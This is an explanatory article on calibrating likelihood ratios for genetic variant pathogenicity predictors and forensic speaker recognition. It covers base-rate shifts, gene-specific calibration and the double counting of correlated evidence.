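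Google DeepMind (2023) used these cut-offs to class 32% of all 71 million possible human missense variants as likely pathogenic. Bergquist and colleagues object to the term because in the clinical guidelines "likely pathogenic" is a conclusion from several kinds of evidence. The 32% doesn't directly contradict the 4.41% base rate, because the 71 million include many variants that have never been found in anyone. The 4.41% is for variants seen in people, and natural selection has already removed some of the most harmful variants from the population.

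AlphaMissense is still a reasonable source of evidence. Its scores of 0.906 and above count as moderate evidence and those of 0.990 and above as strong, and on the 2020 variants it met or exceeded the required ratio at both levels. Bergquist and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the four tools already recommended by ClinGen, a US-based consortium that sets standards for classifying variants. The thresholds for all of these tools come from data pooled over many genes. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* checked two of the four recommended tools, REVEL and BayesDel, gene by gene and found that their genome-wide thresholds often don't hold within a single gene.

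### A raw score can be calibrated too

A local likelihood ratio doesn't require the score to look like a probability. Bergquist and colleagues also calibrated ESM1b, a protein language model that scores a variant by the logarithm of how much less likely the new amino acid is than the original one.

| ESM1b score | How much less likely the new amino acid is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 400 times | Supporting, for *benign* |
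| −7.5 (developers' cut-off) | 1,800 times | None |
| −10.7 | 44,000 times | Supporting, for pathogenic |
| −12.2 | 200,000 times | Moderate, for pathogenic |

An amino acid can thus be 400 times less likely than the original under the model, and its score can still be mild evidence that the variant is harmless. Here, the model's ratio favors the original amino acid, even though the likelihood ratio for disease slightly favors the variant being harmless. Strong evidence for pathogenicity starts at −24.0, but none of the variants from 2020 scored that low, so Bergquist and colleagues couldn't test that threshold on new data.

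### How forensic speaker recognition separates the two faults

Forensic speaker recognition avoids the base-rate problem by reporting likelihood ratios. A system compares a recording of an unknown speaker with one of a suspect. It estimates how many times more often such a close match occurs when both recordings are of the same person than when they are of different people. The court supplies the prior odds from the rest of the case.

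The usual measure of how good these ratios are is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr. Analysts run the system on pairs of recordings for which they know the answer and calculate

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs].

This is the log loss, in bits, of someone who starts with even odds and updates on each reported ratio. The loss rises when same-speaker pairs get low ratios or different-speaker pairs get high ones. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no evidence and has a loss of exactly 1 bit.

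Suppose a system has only two outputs, "similar" and "not similar". It outputs "similar" for 80% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs. The correct likelihood ratios are 80/10 = 8 for "similar" and 20/90 ≈ 0.22 for "not similar".

| Ratios reported | Cllr | Ranking part | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
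| Always 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Analysts split the cost by recalibrating the likelihood ratios on the test pairs, usually with isotonic regression. The remaining cost is the ranking part, and the reduction is the calibration part. This is the earlier division into refinement error and calibration error, applied to likelihood ratios with even prior odds. The second system separates speakers as well as the first, but its ratios exaggerate the strength of the evidence so much that a court would do slightly better to ignore them.

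Cllr would also work for variant scores converted to likelihood ratios. Its two averages count equally however many cases of each kind the test set has, so ClinVar's surplus of pathogenic variants wouldn't distort the result. But Cllr averages over all cases, and very large ratios are rare among negatives. If a system's ratios are correct, at most one different-speaker pair in 10,000 can receive a ratio of 10,000 or more. A test with 2,000 different-speaker pairs would probably include none with a ratio that high, so the system could get an excellent Cllr without the test showing whether its most extreme ratios are right.

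## Does a score carry the same weight in another population?

A score keeps its likelihood ratio in another population if only the base rate differs. If positives or negatives there tend to get different scores than in the original population, the old ratio no longer applies, and estimating the new one usually takes labelled cases from the new population.

### Two kinds of change

In the previous section, the screening model's output of 70% had a likelihood ratio of 21 at every base rate, because 28% of ill people and 1.33% of healthy people got that output in every case.

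Now suppose that 10% of patients at a new clinic are ill, as in the original population, but their disease is milder. Only 14% of the ill people there get an output of 70%, while 46% get 20% and 40% get 5%. Healthy people get the same outputs as before. The ratio for an output of 70% is now 14/1.33 = 10.5, so the probability of illness is 54%. A base-rate correction can't fix this, because the base rate hasn't changed.

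Unlabelled scores can sometimes reveal such a problem. If only the base rate changes, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores for ill people and the old scores for healthy people. The share of patients with an output of 20% must lie between 14% and 32%, whatever the base rate. If 40% of a clinic's patients get that output, the clinic can rule out a pure base-rate change.

The check is weak, though. At the clinic with milder cases, the shares for the three outputs are 80%, 17.4% and 2.6%. If the base rate had instead fallen to 5%, the shares would have been 82.2%, 15.1% and 2.7%, and the difference would be hard to see in a sample of 1,000 patients. An analyst could easily mistake a disease that had become harder to detect for one that had become rarer.

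### A score that only names the group

Take two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 90% are positive, and in group B, 10% are. A model gives everyone in A a score of 90% and everyone in B a score of 10%, so it is perfectly calibrated.

A randomly chosen positive comes from A with probability 0.9, and a randomly chosen negative comes from B with the same probability. The positive therefore scores higher in 81% of pairs. Another 18% are ties, which count half, so the pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within each group, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

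A likelihood ratio and the prior it is applied to have to refer to the same population. In the pooled population, a score of 90% has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. But once someone knows that a person belongs to A, the ratio is 1, because positives and negatives in A all get the same score. If they start from A's base rate of 90% and multiply the odds by the pooled ratio of 9, they get 81 to 1, or 98.8%, when the right answer is still 90%.

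The example also shows that correcting for the base rate can make a score less accurate. Suppose A grows to 80% of the population and the risks within the groups stay the same. The overall base rate rises from 50% to 74%, but a case scored 90% still has a 90% risk. Anyone who updated the prior but kept the old likelihood ratio of 9 would get 96%. The ratio has fallen to 3.2, because more of the negatives now come from A.

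Real scores usually combine information about the group with information about the individual case. In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) evaluated large AI models that had appeared to predict harmful variants with unprecedented accuracy, including outside genes. They found that the results were inflated because pathogenic variants are more common in some genomic contexts than in others. For instance, if nearly all the variants at one kind of site are pathogenic and nearly all those at another are benign, a model can do well on the combined list by recognizing the kind of site.

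The same problem affects comparisons between human populations. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* compared AUCs for people of different genetic ancestry. Databases contain far more people of European ancestry, so they list more of the very rare variants found in that group. Very rare variants are more often harmful, and predictors identify the harmful ones more accurately. The overall AUCs could differ between ancestries even if a predictor treated every variant equally well. This is a good reason to compare variants of similar frequency, as the study also did.

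### Genome-wide thresholds in single genes

Both kinds of change occur between genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the base rate of pathogenic variants in 648 genes ranges from almost 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. A likelihood ratio of 5.79, which is moderate evidence under the genome-wide rules, gives a 21% probability that a variant is pathogenic at the genome-wide base rate of 4.41%, and a 73% probability at a base rate of 32.2%. Correcting for this difference requires only a new prior.

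The ratios also vary between genes. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* examined REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 disease-related genes. For each gene, it counted the wrong predictions in each score interval and compared that count with the maximum implied by the genome-wide thresholds. Only about 10% of the intervals had enough classified variants to test. About 70% of those exceeded the maximum, because scores in those genes were distributed differently from scores across the genome.

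Some of the excess must be due to chance, since many genes have few classified variants. But if every true error rate were exactly at the limit, about half of the intervals would exceed it, so 70% is hard to explain by chance alone. The finding applies to well-studied genes, and the other 90% of intervals remain untested. About 22% of the unclassified ClinVar variants in these genes had scores in one of the failing intervals.

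Geneticists had earlier seen signs that the same score can carry different weight in different genes. *GAVIN*, a 2017 method, set cut-offs for each gene using CADD scores and variant frequency. In genes where CADD worked well, these cut-offs raised median accuracy from 84.5% to 87.5%. *REVEL and BayesDel outperform other in silico meta-predictors for clinical variant classification* found that, in several genes, scores above the usual cut-off for "pathogenic" were evidence that a variant was benign.

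### What a score of 0.75 means in BRCA1

Some variants of the gene BRCA1 greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues (2025), in *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, checked AlphaMissense against a laboratory experiment that measured whether variants in two parts of the protein still worked. Of 337 damaging variants, 84.3% scored 0.75 or more, compared with 12.0% of 1,182 working ones. A score in that range therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which they count as moderate to strong evidence. In the genome-wide table from Bergquist and colleagues, every score from 0.170 to 0.791 is indeterminate, so a score of 0.75 is not evidence in either direction.

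These results conflict less than they seem to. The ratio of 7 is an average over all scores from 0.75 to 1, while the genome-wide table gives the evidence at each score. The BRCA1 results imply that 16 damaging and 62 working variants scored between 0.65 and 0.75. That gives a ratio of (16/337)/(62/1,182) = 0.9, or practically no evidence. A BRCA1 variant that scores exactly 0.75 probably has a ratio well below 7, so a laboratory shouldn't multiply the variant's odds by 7.

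Patient data show that variants above the cut-off are, as a group, associated with breast cancer. In a study of about 100,000 women, 94 of the 53,572 with breast cancer carried a variant that scored at least 0.75, compared with 18 of the 48,048 without cancer. The odds of carrying one were 4.7 times as high among the women with cancer.

A clearer within-class change occurs between positions in the same gene. Where an amino acid is buried in the protein, low AlphaMissense scores were good evidence that a variant was harmless. At surface positions, they provided no statistically significant evidence. Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues suggest that predictors mostly pick up damage to a protein's stability, whereas a surface variant can also do harm by disrupting contact with other proteins, and would then be pathogenic despite a low score.

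The sample is small, because only about 30 of the 428 exposed variants (7%) had impaired function. Position changes the prior as well as the weight of the score, since 42% of variants at buried positions were impaired, compared with 7% at exposed ones. A variant at an exposed position is therefore probably harmless even before anyone looks at its score.

### Finer groups and fewer labels

Calibrating every gene separately would avoid averaging over unlike genes, but most genes have too few labelled variants. Suppose a narrow range of scores contains a pathogenic and b benign variants. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then roughly

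√(1/a + 1/b).

In the previous section's window of 60 pathogenic and 40 benign variants, the lower bound on a ratio of 3 was about 2.1. With 6 pathogenic and 4 benign variants, the bound drops to about 1.0, so the score can't count as evidence. A gene-specific ratio may be closer to the truth on average but still too uncertain to use.

Chen and colleagues worked around this in two ways. For genes with a moderate number of labels, they replaced the narrow windows with methods that fit one curve to all the scores. They compared 11 methods in simulations and chose the one that best suited each gene's base rate and labels. Simple curves such as Platt scaling and beta calibration worked best with few labels, and more flexible methods worked best with more. Even so, only 132 genes qualified, about 3% of those linked to disease.

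For another 2,637 genes, they grouped *protein domains*, which are parts of proteins with their own structure, by how a predictor's scores for all possible missense variants were distributed. This step needs no labels. They then pooled the labelled variants within each group, assuming that domains with similar scores overall also have similar scores for pathogenic variants and for benign ones.

One gene can need two calibrations. In COL12A1, the fibronectin domains tend to get low REVEL scores and the collagen domains high ones, so the two kinds of domain belong to different groups. Calibrating the collagen group separately cut the number of possible variants in that group with no evidence from 7,707 to 1,445.

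Across genes, the median share of variants that received some evidence rose from 68% to 80% with gene-specific calibration and to 74% with domain groups. More evidence helps only if it points in the right direction. In MSH2, a gene linked to bowel cancer, the share of classified variants with evidence in the right direction was 53% with genome-wide REVEL thresholds and 93% with gene-specific thresholds.

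MSH2 is an unusually good case. Chen and colleagues also compared each interval's actual likelihood ratio with the ratio it was supposed to have, then tallied which calibration came closer in each gene.

| Predictor | Genes | Gene-specific better | Tie | Genome-wide better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 101 | 65 | 10 | 26 |
| MutPred2 | 105 | 51 | 20 | 34 |
| AlphaMissense | 98 | 47 | 17 | 34 |

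The advantage for AlphaMissense was not statistically significant. The genome-wide thresholds still did better in about a quarter to a third of genes, as we would expect if finer calibration removes bias but adds noise.

Most of these labels have the circularity problem from the previous section, since laboratories may have used predictors to assign them. Chen and colleagues therefore tested variants that expert panels could classify without computational evidence. Gene-specific calibration of REVEL matched or beat the genome-wide thresholds in 12 of 16 genes. Calibration by domain group improved accuracy in only 7 of 14 genes and performed about as well as the genome-wide thresholds overall. Calibrating a well-studied gene by itself therefore looks well supported, with weaker support for domain groups.

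Combining the two approaches raised accuracy from 71% to 78% for AlphaMissense and from 73% to 75% for REVEL, but lowered it from 74% to 71% for MutPred2. Finer calibration can make a predictor less accurate, so a laboratory should check its effect on the predictor it plans to use.

### AlphaGenome and the rest of the genome

About 98% of human DNA doesn't code for proteins, and much of the research on variants in that DNA concerns gene activity. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, takes a million DNA letters as input and predicts thousands of molecular measurements. According to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, it matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests on variants.

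*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) tested whether AlphaGenome's raw scores mean the same thing across the genome, using 20,549 variants in 15 stretches of regulatory DNA. For each stretch, it divided the spread of AlphaGenome's predicted effects on gene expression by the spread of the effects measured in laboratory assays. This ratio would be constant if the scale were the same everywhere, but it ranged from 0.03 to 5.79 and was generally high close to the start of a gene and low far away. A score of 0.1 is therefore ordinary near a gene but extreme at a distant site.

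When the study pooled all 15 stretches, the AUC for picking out variants with a measurable effect was only 0.56. Weak ranking within the stretches seems at least as important a cause as the inconsistent scale, which is the study's main explanation. The correlation between predicted and measured effects within a stretch ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, with a median of 0.19. These correlations cast doubt on the study's claim that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within each stretch. Rescaling each stretch separately raised the pooled AUC to just 0.59, and the uncertainty interval for the gain included zero.

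The assays are also an imperfect standard because they measure the effect of a piece of DNA on a test gene, outside its normal place in the genome. A distant piece of DNA may have less effect on its natural target than on the test gene, so some of the mismatch could reflect a real biological difference.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) introduced the AVI score, which combines AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense into one number for ranking variants anywhere in the genome. A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10%, and a score of 30 puts it in the top 0.1% (Fortune, 2026). This common scale lets users compare variants by rank, but a variant in the top 0.1% could have a likelihood ratio of 5 or 500, and the ratio could differ between coding and non-coding DNA. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGenome is not validated for clinical use.

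### Finding miscalibration in unknown groups

The groups so far were genes, domains or stretches of DNA that analysts could name in advance. A model can also be miscalibrated for groups that nobody thought to check. For example, the two halves of the screening model's 20% group had real risks of 5% and 35%.

An analyst can find such groups by calculating each labelled case's signed error, y − p, where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and then looking for features that predict this error. For example, a small decision tree will split the cases by age if age separates the positive errors from the negative ones. Another method averages the signed errors of each case's neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. For images or text, where raw features are a poor guide to similarity, the analyst can train a network to place cases with similar calibration errors close together.

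Like gene-specific calibration, these methods give noisy estimates for small regions. In a group of 400 people with a predicted risk of 60%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a ten-point error is unlikely to be chance. With 25 people, the standard error is 9.8 points, and the same error could easily be chance. Testing many regions also produces false alarms. Among 100 regions with no real miscalibration, about five will fail a test at the usual 5% level, so the analyst needs to confirm any discovery on fresh cases.

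Passi and colleagues found that variant predictors that looked well calibrated overall were markedly miscalibrated within subgroups of variants. They built a method that calibrates the protein language model ESM1b according to properties of the affected amino acid, which raised the model's overall AUC from 0.912 to 0.924.

### Why separate calibration can change the ranking

That rise in AUC is possible because each hospital gets its own recalibration function. A single increasing function would keep all the scores in the same order, but separate functions can change the order of patients from different hospitals. Suppose a model gives 70% to a patient in one hospital and 60% to a patient in another. If the outcome occurs in only 40% of the first hospital's patients who score 70%, and the second hospital's 60% is correct, separate calibration reverses the order of the two patients. The order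 within each hospital stays the same.

Durfee, Gupta and Basu (2022), in *Heterogeneous Calibration*, prove that calibrating every group perfectly gives the highest AUC possible from the score and the group together. The main idea fits in one line. Take two sets of people, each with a single score and group, whose true frequencies are c₁ and c₂. Ranking the first set higher puts more pairs in the right order than ranking it lower when

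c₁(1 − c₂) > c₂(1 − c₁),

which simplifies to c₁ > c₂. The best order is therefore the order of the true frequencies, and perfect calibration within groups recovers it. With real data, errors in the estimated frequencies can put groups in the wrong order.

Durfee and colleagues also show how overconfidence can damage a ranking. In their example, a network uses many complicated features and one simple yes/no feature that is right three quarters of the time. The network overfits its training cases, so it relies too much on the complicated features and adds only 1.8 to the score when the simple one is present. Its AUC on new cases is 0.83, which rises to 0.85 if the 1.8 is doubled to 3.6. Rescaling the whole score would not have changed the AUC, because the problem was that the network left too small a gap between cases with the simple feature and cases without it.

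But an increase in pooled AUC doesn't necessarily mean better evidence about individual cases. If the model for groups A and B gave random scores instead, its pooled AUC would be 0.5. Calibrating it separately in each group would turn every score in A into 90% and every score in B into 10%, raising the pooled AUC to 0.90. The scores still couldn't separate one member of A from another. Passi and colleagues' smaller gain could come partly from the same effect, and the AUC within each subgroup would show how much.

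## How should a score be combined with other evidence?

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the right answer only if the pieces of evidence are independent among positives and also among negatives. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. For two test results A and B, the correct combined ratio is always

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B | ill, A) / P(B | healthy, A).

The last factor is what B adds for someone who already knows A. If the results are conditionally independent, it equals B's ordinary likelihood ratio. Otherwise, using the ordinary ratio can double-count the information A and B share.

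Suppose each of two tests is positive for 60% of ill people and 6% of healthy people, so a positive result on either has a likelihood ratio of 10. The strength of two positive results as evidence of illness depends on how often both tests are positive for the same people in each group.

| Overlap between the tests | Ill people positive on both | Healthy people positive on both | Likelihood ratio |
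|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 36% | 0.36% | 100 |
| Same false alarms | 36% | 6% | 6 |
| Same detections | 60% | 0.36% | 167 |
| Same false alarms and detections | 60% | 6% | 10 |

If both tests give false positives for the same healthy people, two positives are weaker evidence of disease than one. A healthy person who tests positive on the first test is then certain to test positive on the second, while an ill person has only a 60% chance of doing so. Shared false positives are therefore the main danger when combining positive results. A score can also repeat information already in the prior, as did the model in the previous section that only revealed which group a person belonged to.

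### Two correlated scores

To find the size of the error for continuous scores, suppose two equally good scores, x and y, each follow the normal curves used earlier for a single score, with means of 0 and d and a standard deviation of 1. The log likelihood ratio of x is then dx − d²/2, so adding the two log ratios gives d(x + y − d).

Now suppose the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of r within each class. The difference x − y has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of the sum, so only x + y carries evidence. The sum has a mean of 0 or 2d and a variance of 2 + 2r. For two normal curves with equal variance, the log likelihood ratio is the gap between the means, times the distance from their midpoint, divided by the variance:

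2d(x + y − d)/(2 + 2r) = d(x + y − d)/(1 + r).

Multiplying the two ratios therefore overstates the log likelihood ratio by a factor of 1 + r. The table shows this effect for two scores that each have a ratio of 10.

| Correlation within each class | Correct combined ratio | Probability, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 35 | 79% |
| 0.67 | 16 | 64% |
| 1 | 10 | 53% |

A correlation of 0.67 is realistic for variant predictors. Pejaver and colleagues found that correlation between PolyPhen-2 and CADD on their set of rare variants from the general population. Only about 4% of those variants should be pathogenic, so the figure mostly reflects benign ones. SIFT, another older predictor, had correlations of just under 0.5 with both.

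Adding more tools of the same kind helps very little. With k equally good scores, the sum of their log ratios is divided by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two scores. Ten tools with a ratio of 10 each and correlations of 0.67 have a combined ratio of 26, whereas multiplying their ratios gives ten billion.

This error doesn't affect the AUC, because dividing every combined log ratio by 1.67 leaves the order of the cases unchanged. It would show up in a calibration check as a slope of 1/1.67 = 0.60 instead of 1.

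A second score can be good by itself and still add nothing to the first. If the two scores have correlation r, and the second score's separation between the classes is r times that of the first, the best combination gives the second score zero weight. For example, when the correlation is 0.67, a score with an AUC of 0.80 adds no information to one with an AUC of 0.90.

### Points that add up log-odds

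Clinical geneticists often combine evidence by adding points. Supporting evidence counts 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, with negative points for evidence that a variant is benign. Points are log-odds on a convenient scale. With the 10% prior, very strong evidence has a likelihood ratio of 350, so each point multiplies the odds by the eighth root of 350, or 2.08. A variant with n points has posterior odds of

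(1/9) × 2.08ⁿ.

| Total points | Class | Probability of being pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | At least 99.4% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 98.8% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain | 10% to 81% |
| −1 or less | Likely benign or benign | At most 5% |

The earlier combination of one strong and one moderate piece of evidence totals 6 points, the minimum for "likely pathogenic". Adding the points assumes conditional independence, as multiplying the ratios does. If two scores of 2 points each have a correlation of 0.67, they are worth about 2.4 points together instead of 4.

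Version 4 of the clinical guidelines, which is still a draft, would make a points system official. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* records the start of the third pilot phase on 14 July 2026, and ClinGen says the pilot calculator is not for clinical use.

*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports on an earlier phase in which clinical laboratories classified 30 variants from the same supplied evidence. Each variant received about 26 classifications. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was pathogenic, uncertain or benign (counting the "likely" classes with the definite ones).

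This measures whether people apply the rules consistently, not whether the answers are right. For four variants, more than 20% of participants disagreed with the result. Three of those were classified as "likely benign" on the basis of a single negative point, which lowers the probability of pathogenicity only from 10% to 5%.

### Predictors added to laboratory assays

Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, tested how well variants can be classified using only predictors and laboratory experiments. They used assays that measure the effects of thousands of variants at once, covering about 240,000 variants in 39 genes after filtering. For each variant, they added the assay's points to those of one predictor and classified the variant by the total.

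They first tried this on 10,228 variants that ClinVar already lists as pathogenic or benign, using REVEL as the predictor.

| Result | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as ClinVar | 7,085 | 69% |
| Uncertain | About 3,080 | 30% |
| Opposite class | 67 | 0.66% |

The 0.66% error rate includes the uncertain variants in the denominator. Among variants that received a definite class, the rate is 67 out of 7,152, or 0.94%. With AlphaMissense instead of REVEL, 1.14% of all variants got the opposite class.

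ClinVar's labels may depend on predictors, so Tejura and colleagues ran a second test on variants from a ClinGen database that lists the evidence behind each classification. They removed all predictor and assay evidence and kept the 194 variants that could still be classified. The combined points disagreed with 2.23% of these classifications, or about four variants. With so few disagreements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

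The workflow gave a definite class to 12,135 of 16,115 uncertain variants, or 75%. Most became benign or likely benign, and only 951 became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. All 951 had assay evidence, and 82% also had predictor evidence. A third of the variants that stayed uncertain had opposing predictor and assay evidence, which usually cancelled to zero.

These results are good evidence that adding the two kinds of points works well enough to sort most variants in these genes, but they don't show that the totals are calibrated. Testing that would require checking whether about 90% of variants with 6 points are pathogenic, and so on for each total. The results also exclude variants for which assays conflicted, so the error rate on all variants could be higher.

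Of the 13,050 reclassifications as benign or likely benign, the weakest are the 693 that rest on a single negative point. Tejura and colleagues warn that many of these will be wrong. They estimate that a predictor or assay producing such weak evidence would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants.

Predictors and assays can also make the same mistake. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared predictors with two assays of STK11, a cancer-related protein. The predictors and the assay of enzyme activity both missed a defect in one variant, H202R. The second assay, which measured STK11's effect on another protein, p53, showed a loss of function. The variant probably disrupts binding to p53 but not enzyme activity. A laboratory that ran only the first assay would have had two seemingly independent pieces of evidence that the variant was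 harmless.

The two assays agreed on 27 of 28 variants, and each counted for one point. This counts some evidence twice if the assays tend to be wrong about the same variants. Their agreement alone can't establish that, because two assays that are each right 98% of the time would agree on about 96% of variants even if their errors were independent.

### Safeguards against double counting

ClinGen's current recommendations reduce double counting with a few rules, the first of which is to choose one predictor before seeing any results. A laboratory that checks several tools and reports the most alarming result overstates its evidence, even if it counts only that result. Suppose four tools each flag 60% of pathogenic variants and 6% of benign ones, independently within each class. At least one tool flags 97% of the pathogenic variants and 22% of the benign ones. A flag from whichever tool raises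 one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.4, compared with 10 for a single tool chosen in advance.

The 2015 guidelines instead asked for several tools to agree. Pejaver and colleagues tested this with SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD. At the cut-offs recommended by the tools' developers, neither any pair nor all three together reached even supporting evidence. In the STK11 comparison, the best predictors correlated more strongly with each other than with the experiment, probably because they use similar features and training data. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Treccarichi, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that a further tool is useful mainly if it provides complementary information, not because it agrees with the others.

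The second rule is to avoid predictors that use *allele frequency*, meaning how common a variant is in the population. Geneticists already count frequency as separate evidence, because a variant that is common in healthy people is unlikely to cause a severe rare disease. Bergquist and colleagues add that such a predictor would need a different calibration for each range of frequencies.

A model's scores may partly reflect population frequency even when frequency is not one of its inputs. AlphaMissense, for example, learned from variants seen in the population as examples of harmless ones. The prior can also reflect frequency, since the 4.41% figure is for variants with a frequency below 1%, so extra points for rarity would partly count the same information twice. According to ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a set of notes on an early version of the new draft,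 absence from population databases would no longer earn any points by itself.

Third, some kinds of evidence share a maximum number of points. A variant can earn points for lying in a critical part of a protein, but predictors often detect the same thing through evolutionary conservation. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) warns about this overlap for tools that combine other tools' scores. Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit the predictor and the location to a combined 4 points. A strong predictor score and a moderate location would otherwise total 6 points, enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. The cap leaves it uncertain unless there is other evidence.

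A cap is a rough correction. It doesn't affect a moderate score combined with a moderate location, which still count for the full 4 points however much they overlap. It can also discard real evidence when the score and location are independent. The calculator for draft version 4 also has a cap on predicted and functional data.

### Why an overall correlation can mislead

Analysts sometimes check whether two scores are independent by calculating their correlation over all cases. Gogal, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this in *The prevalence of protein misfolding as a mechanism for hereditary deafness* before multiplying two likelihood ratios for variants in deafness genes. One ratio came from REVEL and the other from a program that predicts how much a variant destabilizes the folded protein. REVEL alone gave 12,879 uncertain variants a probability of at least 98%. Multiplying the ratios more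 than doubled that number, to 28,866.

Regressing the stability predictions on REVEL gave an R² of 0.16, and regressing them on CADD gave 0.08. In their discussion, Gogal and colleagues call these values correlation coefficients and describe them as relatively small. But R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlations are about 0.40 and 0.28.

Two good scores correlate over all cases because both tend to be higher for positives, so their overall correlation doesn't establish that combining them would count the same evidence twice. For example, if two normal scores each have an AUC of 0.90, half the cases are positive, and the scores are independent within each class, their overall correlation is still 0.45. A correlation of 0.40 can therefore occur without any double counting.

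Conversely, when positives are rare, two scores can be strongly correlated among positives but only weakly correlated overall. Suppose 5% of cases are positive, and positives average one standard deviation higher than negatives on both scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9 among positives and 0 among negatives, the overall correlation is only 0.09. Independence therefore has to be checked separately in each class, and Gogal and colleagues' article describes no such check.

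They also cite a low false positive rate as evidence that the overlap is harmless. With one prior of 12.6% for all the genes, the product put 94 of 68,480 benign variants (0.14%) above the 98% threshold. But reaching 98% from that prior requires a likelihood ratio of about 340. This threshold catches half of the pathogenic variants, so it can flag at most 0.15% of the benign ones if its probabilities are right, and the observed rate is only just below that limit.

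The labelled variants allow a more direct check.

| Labelled variants at 98% or above | Pathogenic | Benign | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL alone | 3,156 | 24 | 131 to 1 |
| REVEL × stability | 4,999 | 94 | 53 to 1 |
| Net addition | 1,843 | 70 | 26 to 1 |

Every variant above the 98% threshold should have odds of at least 49 to 1. The net addition has about half those odds, which suggests that the product overstates the evidence for the variants it adds. This isn't conclusive, because some variants may have dropped below the threshold, the same labels were used to estimate the ratios, and some of the variants were in REVEL's training data.

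Gogal and colleagues expect fewer than 100 mistakes among the 28,866 flagged variants, but their false positive rate is a share of all benign variants, not of the flagged ones. If 90% of the 303,577 uncertain variants are benign, a rate of 0.14% would produce about 380 mistakes.

Pejaver and colleagues advised against combining a stability predictor with a general missense predictor in this way. The added information may still be useful, but using it requires a method that measures how much the two predictors' information overlaps.

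### Joint likelihood ratios and joint models

The most direct method is to estimate one likelihood ratio for the combination. An analyst divides each score into ranges and counts the positives and negatives in each pair of ranges. These counts reflect any overlap between the scores, so the analyst does not have to assume that the scores are independent. Pejaver and colleagues used such joint ratios in their test of SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD.

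The drawback is the amount of data required. Two scores with ten ranges each make 100 combinations, and three scores make 1,000. The deafness database has 9,865 pathogenic and 68,480 benign variants, which for two scores is an average of about 99 and 685 per combination. Some combinations would have been nearly empty, but many would have had enough variants to compare the joint ratio with the product.

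With fewer labels, a simple model usually works better. For two log likelihood ratios, L₁ and L₂, an analyst can fit the logistic regression

log-odds of the event = a + b₁L₁ + b₂L₂.

If the scores are conditionally independent, both weights should be about 1. For two equally good normal scores with a correlation of 0.67, both should be about 0.60, the correction derived above. The model estimates this correction from the labels, so nobody has to know the correlation in advance. If one score adds nothing to the other, its weight will be close to zero.

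With 300 labelled cases, fitting three numbers adds only about 0.005 to the expected log loss. The labelled cases must not have been used to train either score, since an overfitted score would get too much weight. As with a single score, the analyst has to remove the labelled cases' base rate before using the result elsewhere.

REVEL is itself a joint model that combines 13 tools. Tejura and colleagues also used joint models for the genes *TP53* and *F9*, which each had several assays. This avoided treating each assay as separate evidence.

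### Why averaging calibrated forecasts loses calibration

Another common approach is to average the probabilities, but Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

For a simple average, the proof takes a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, and let m be their average. Among cases with forecast p, the mean of Y is p, so E[Yp] = E[p²]. In the same way, E[Yq] = E[q²]. Averaging these gives

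E[Ym] = E[(p² + q²)/2] = E[m²] + E[(p − q)²]/4.

If m were calibrated, E[Ym] would equal E[m²], so the last term would be zero. This happens only if the two forecasts are always the same.

Because the last term is positive, outcomes vary with m more steeply than they should, so the averages tend to be too close to the base rate. For example, suppose half of a population is ill, and two conditionally independent tests are each right 80% of the time.

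| Forecasts from the two tests | Share of people | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

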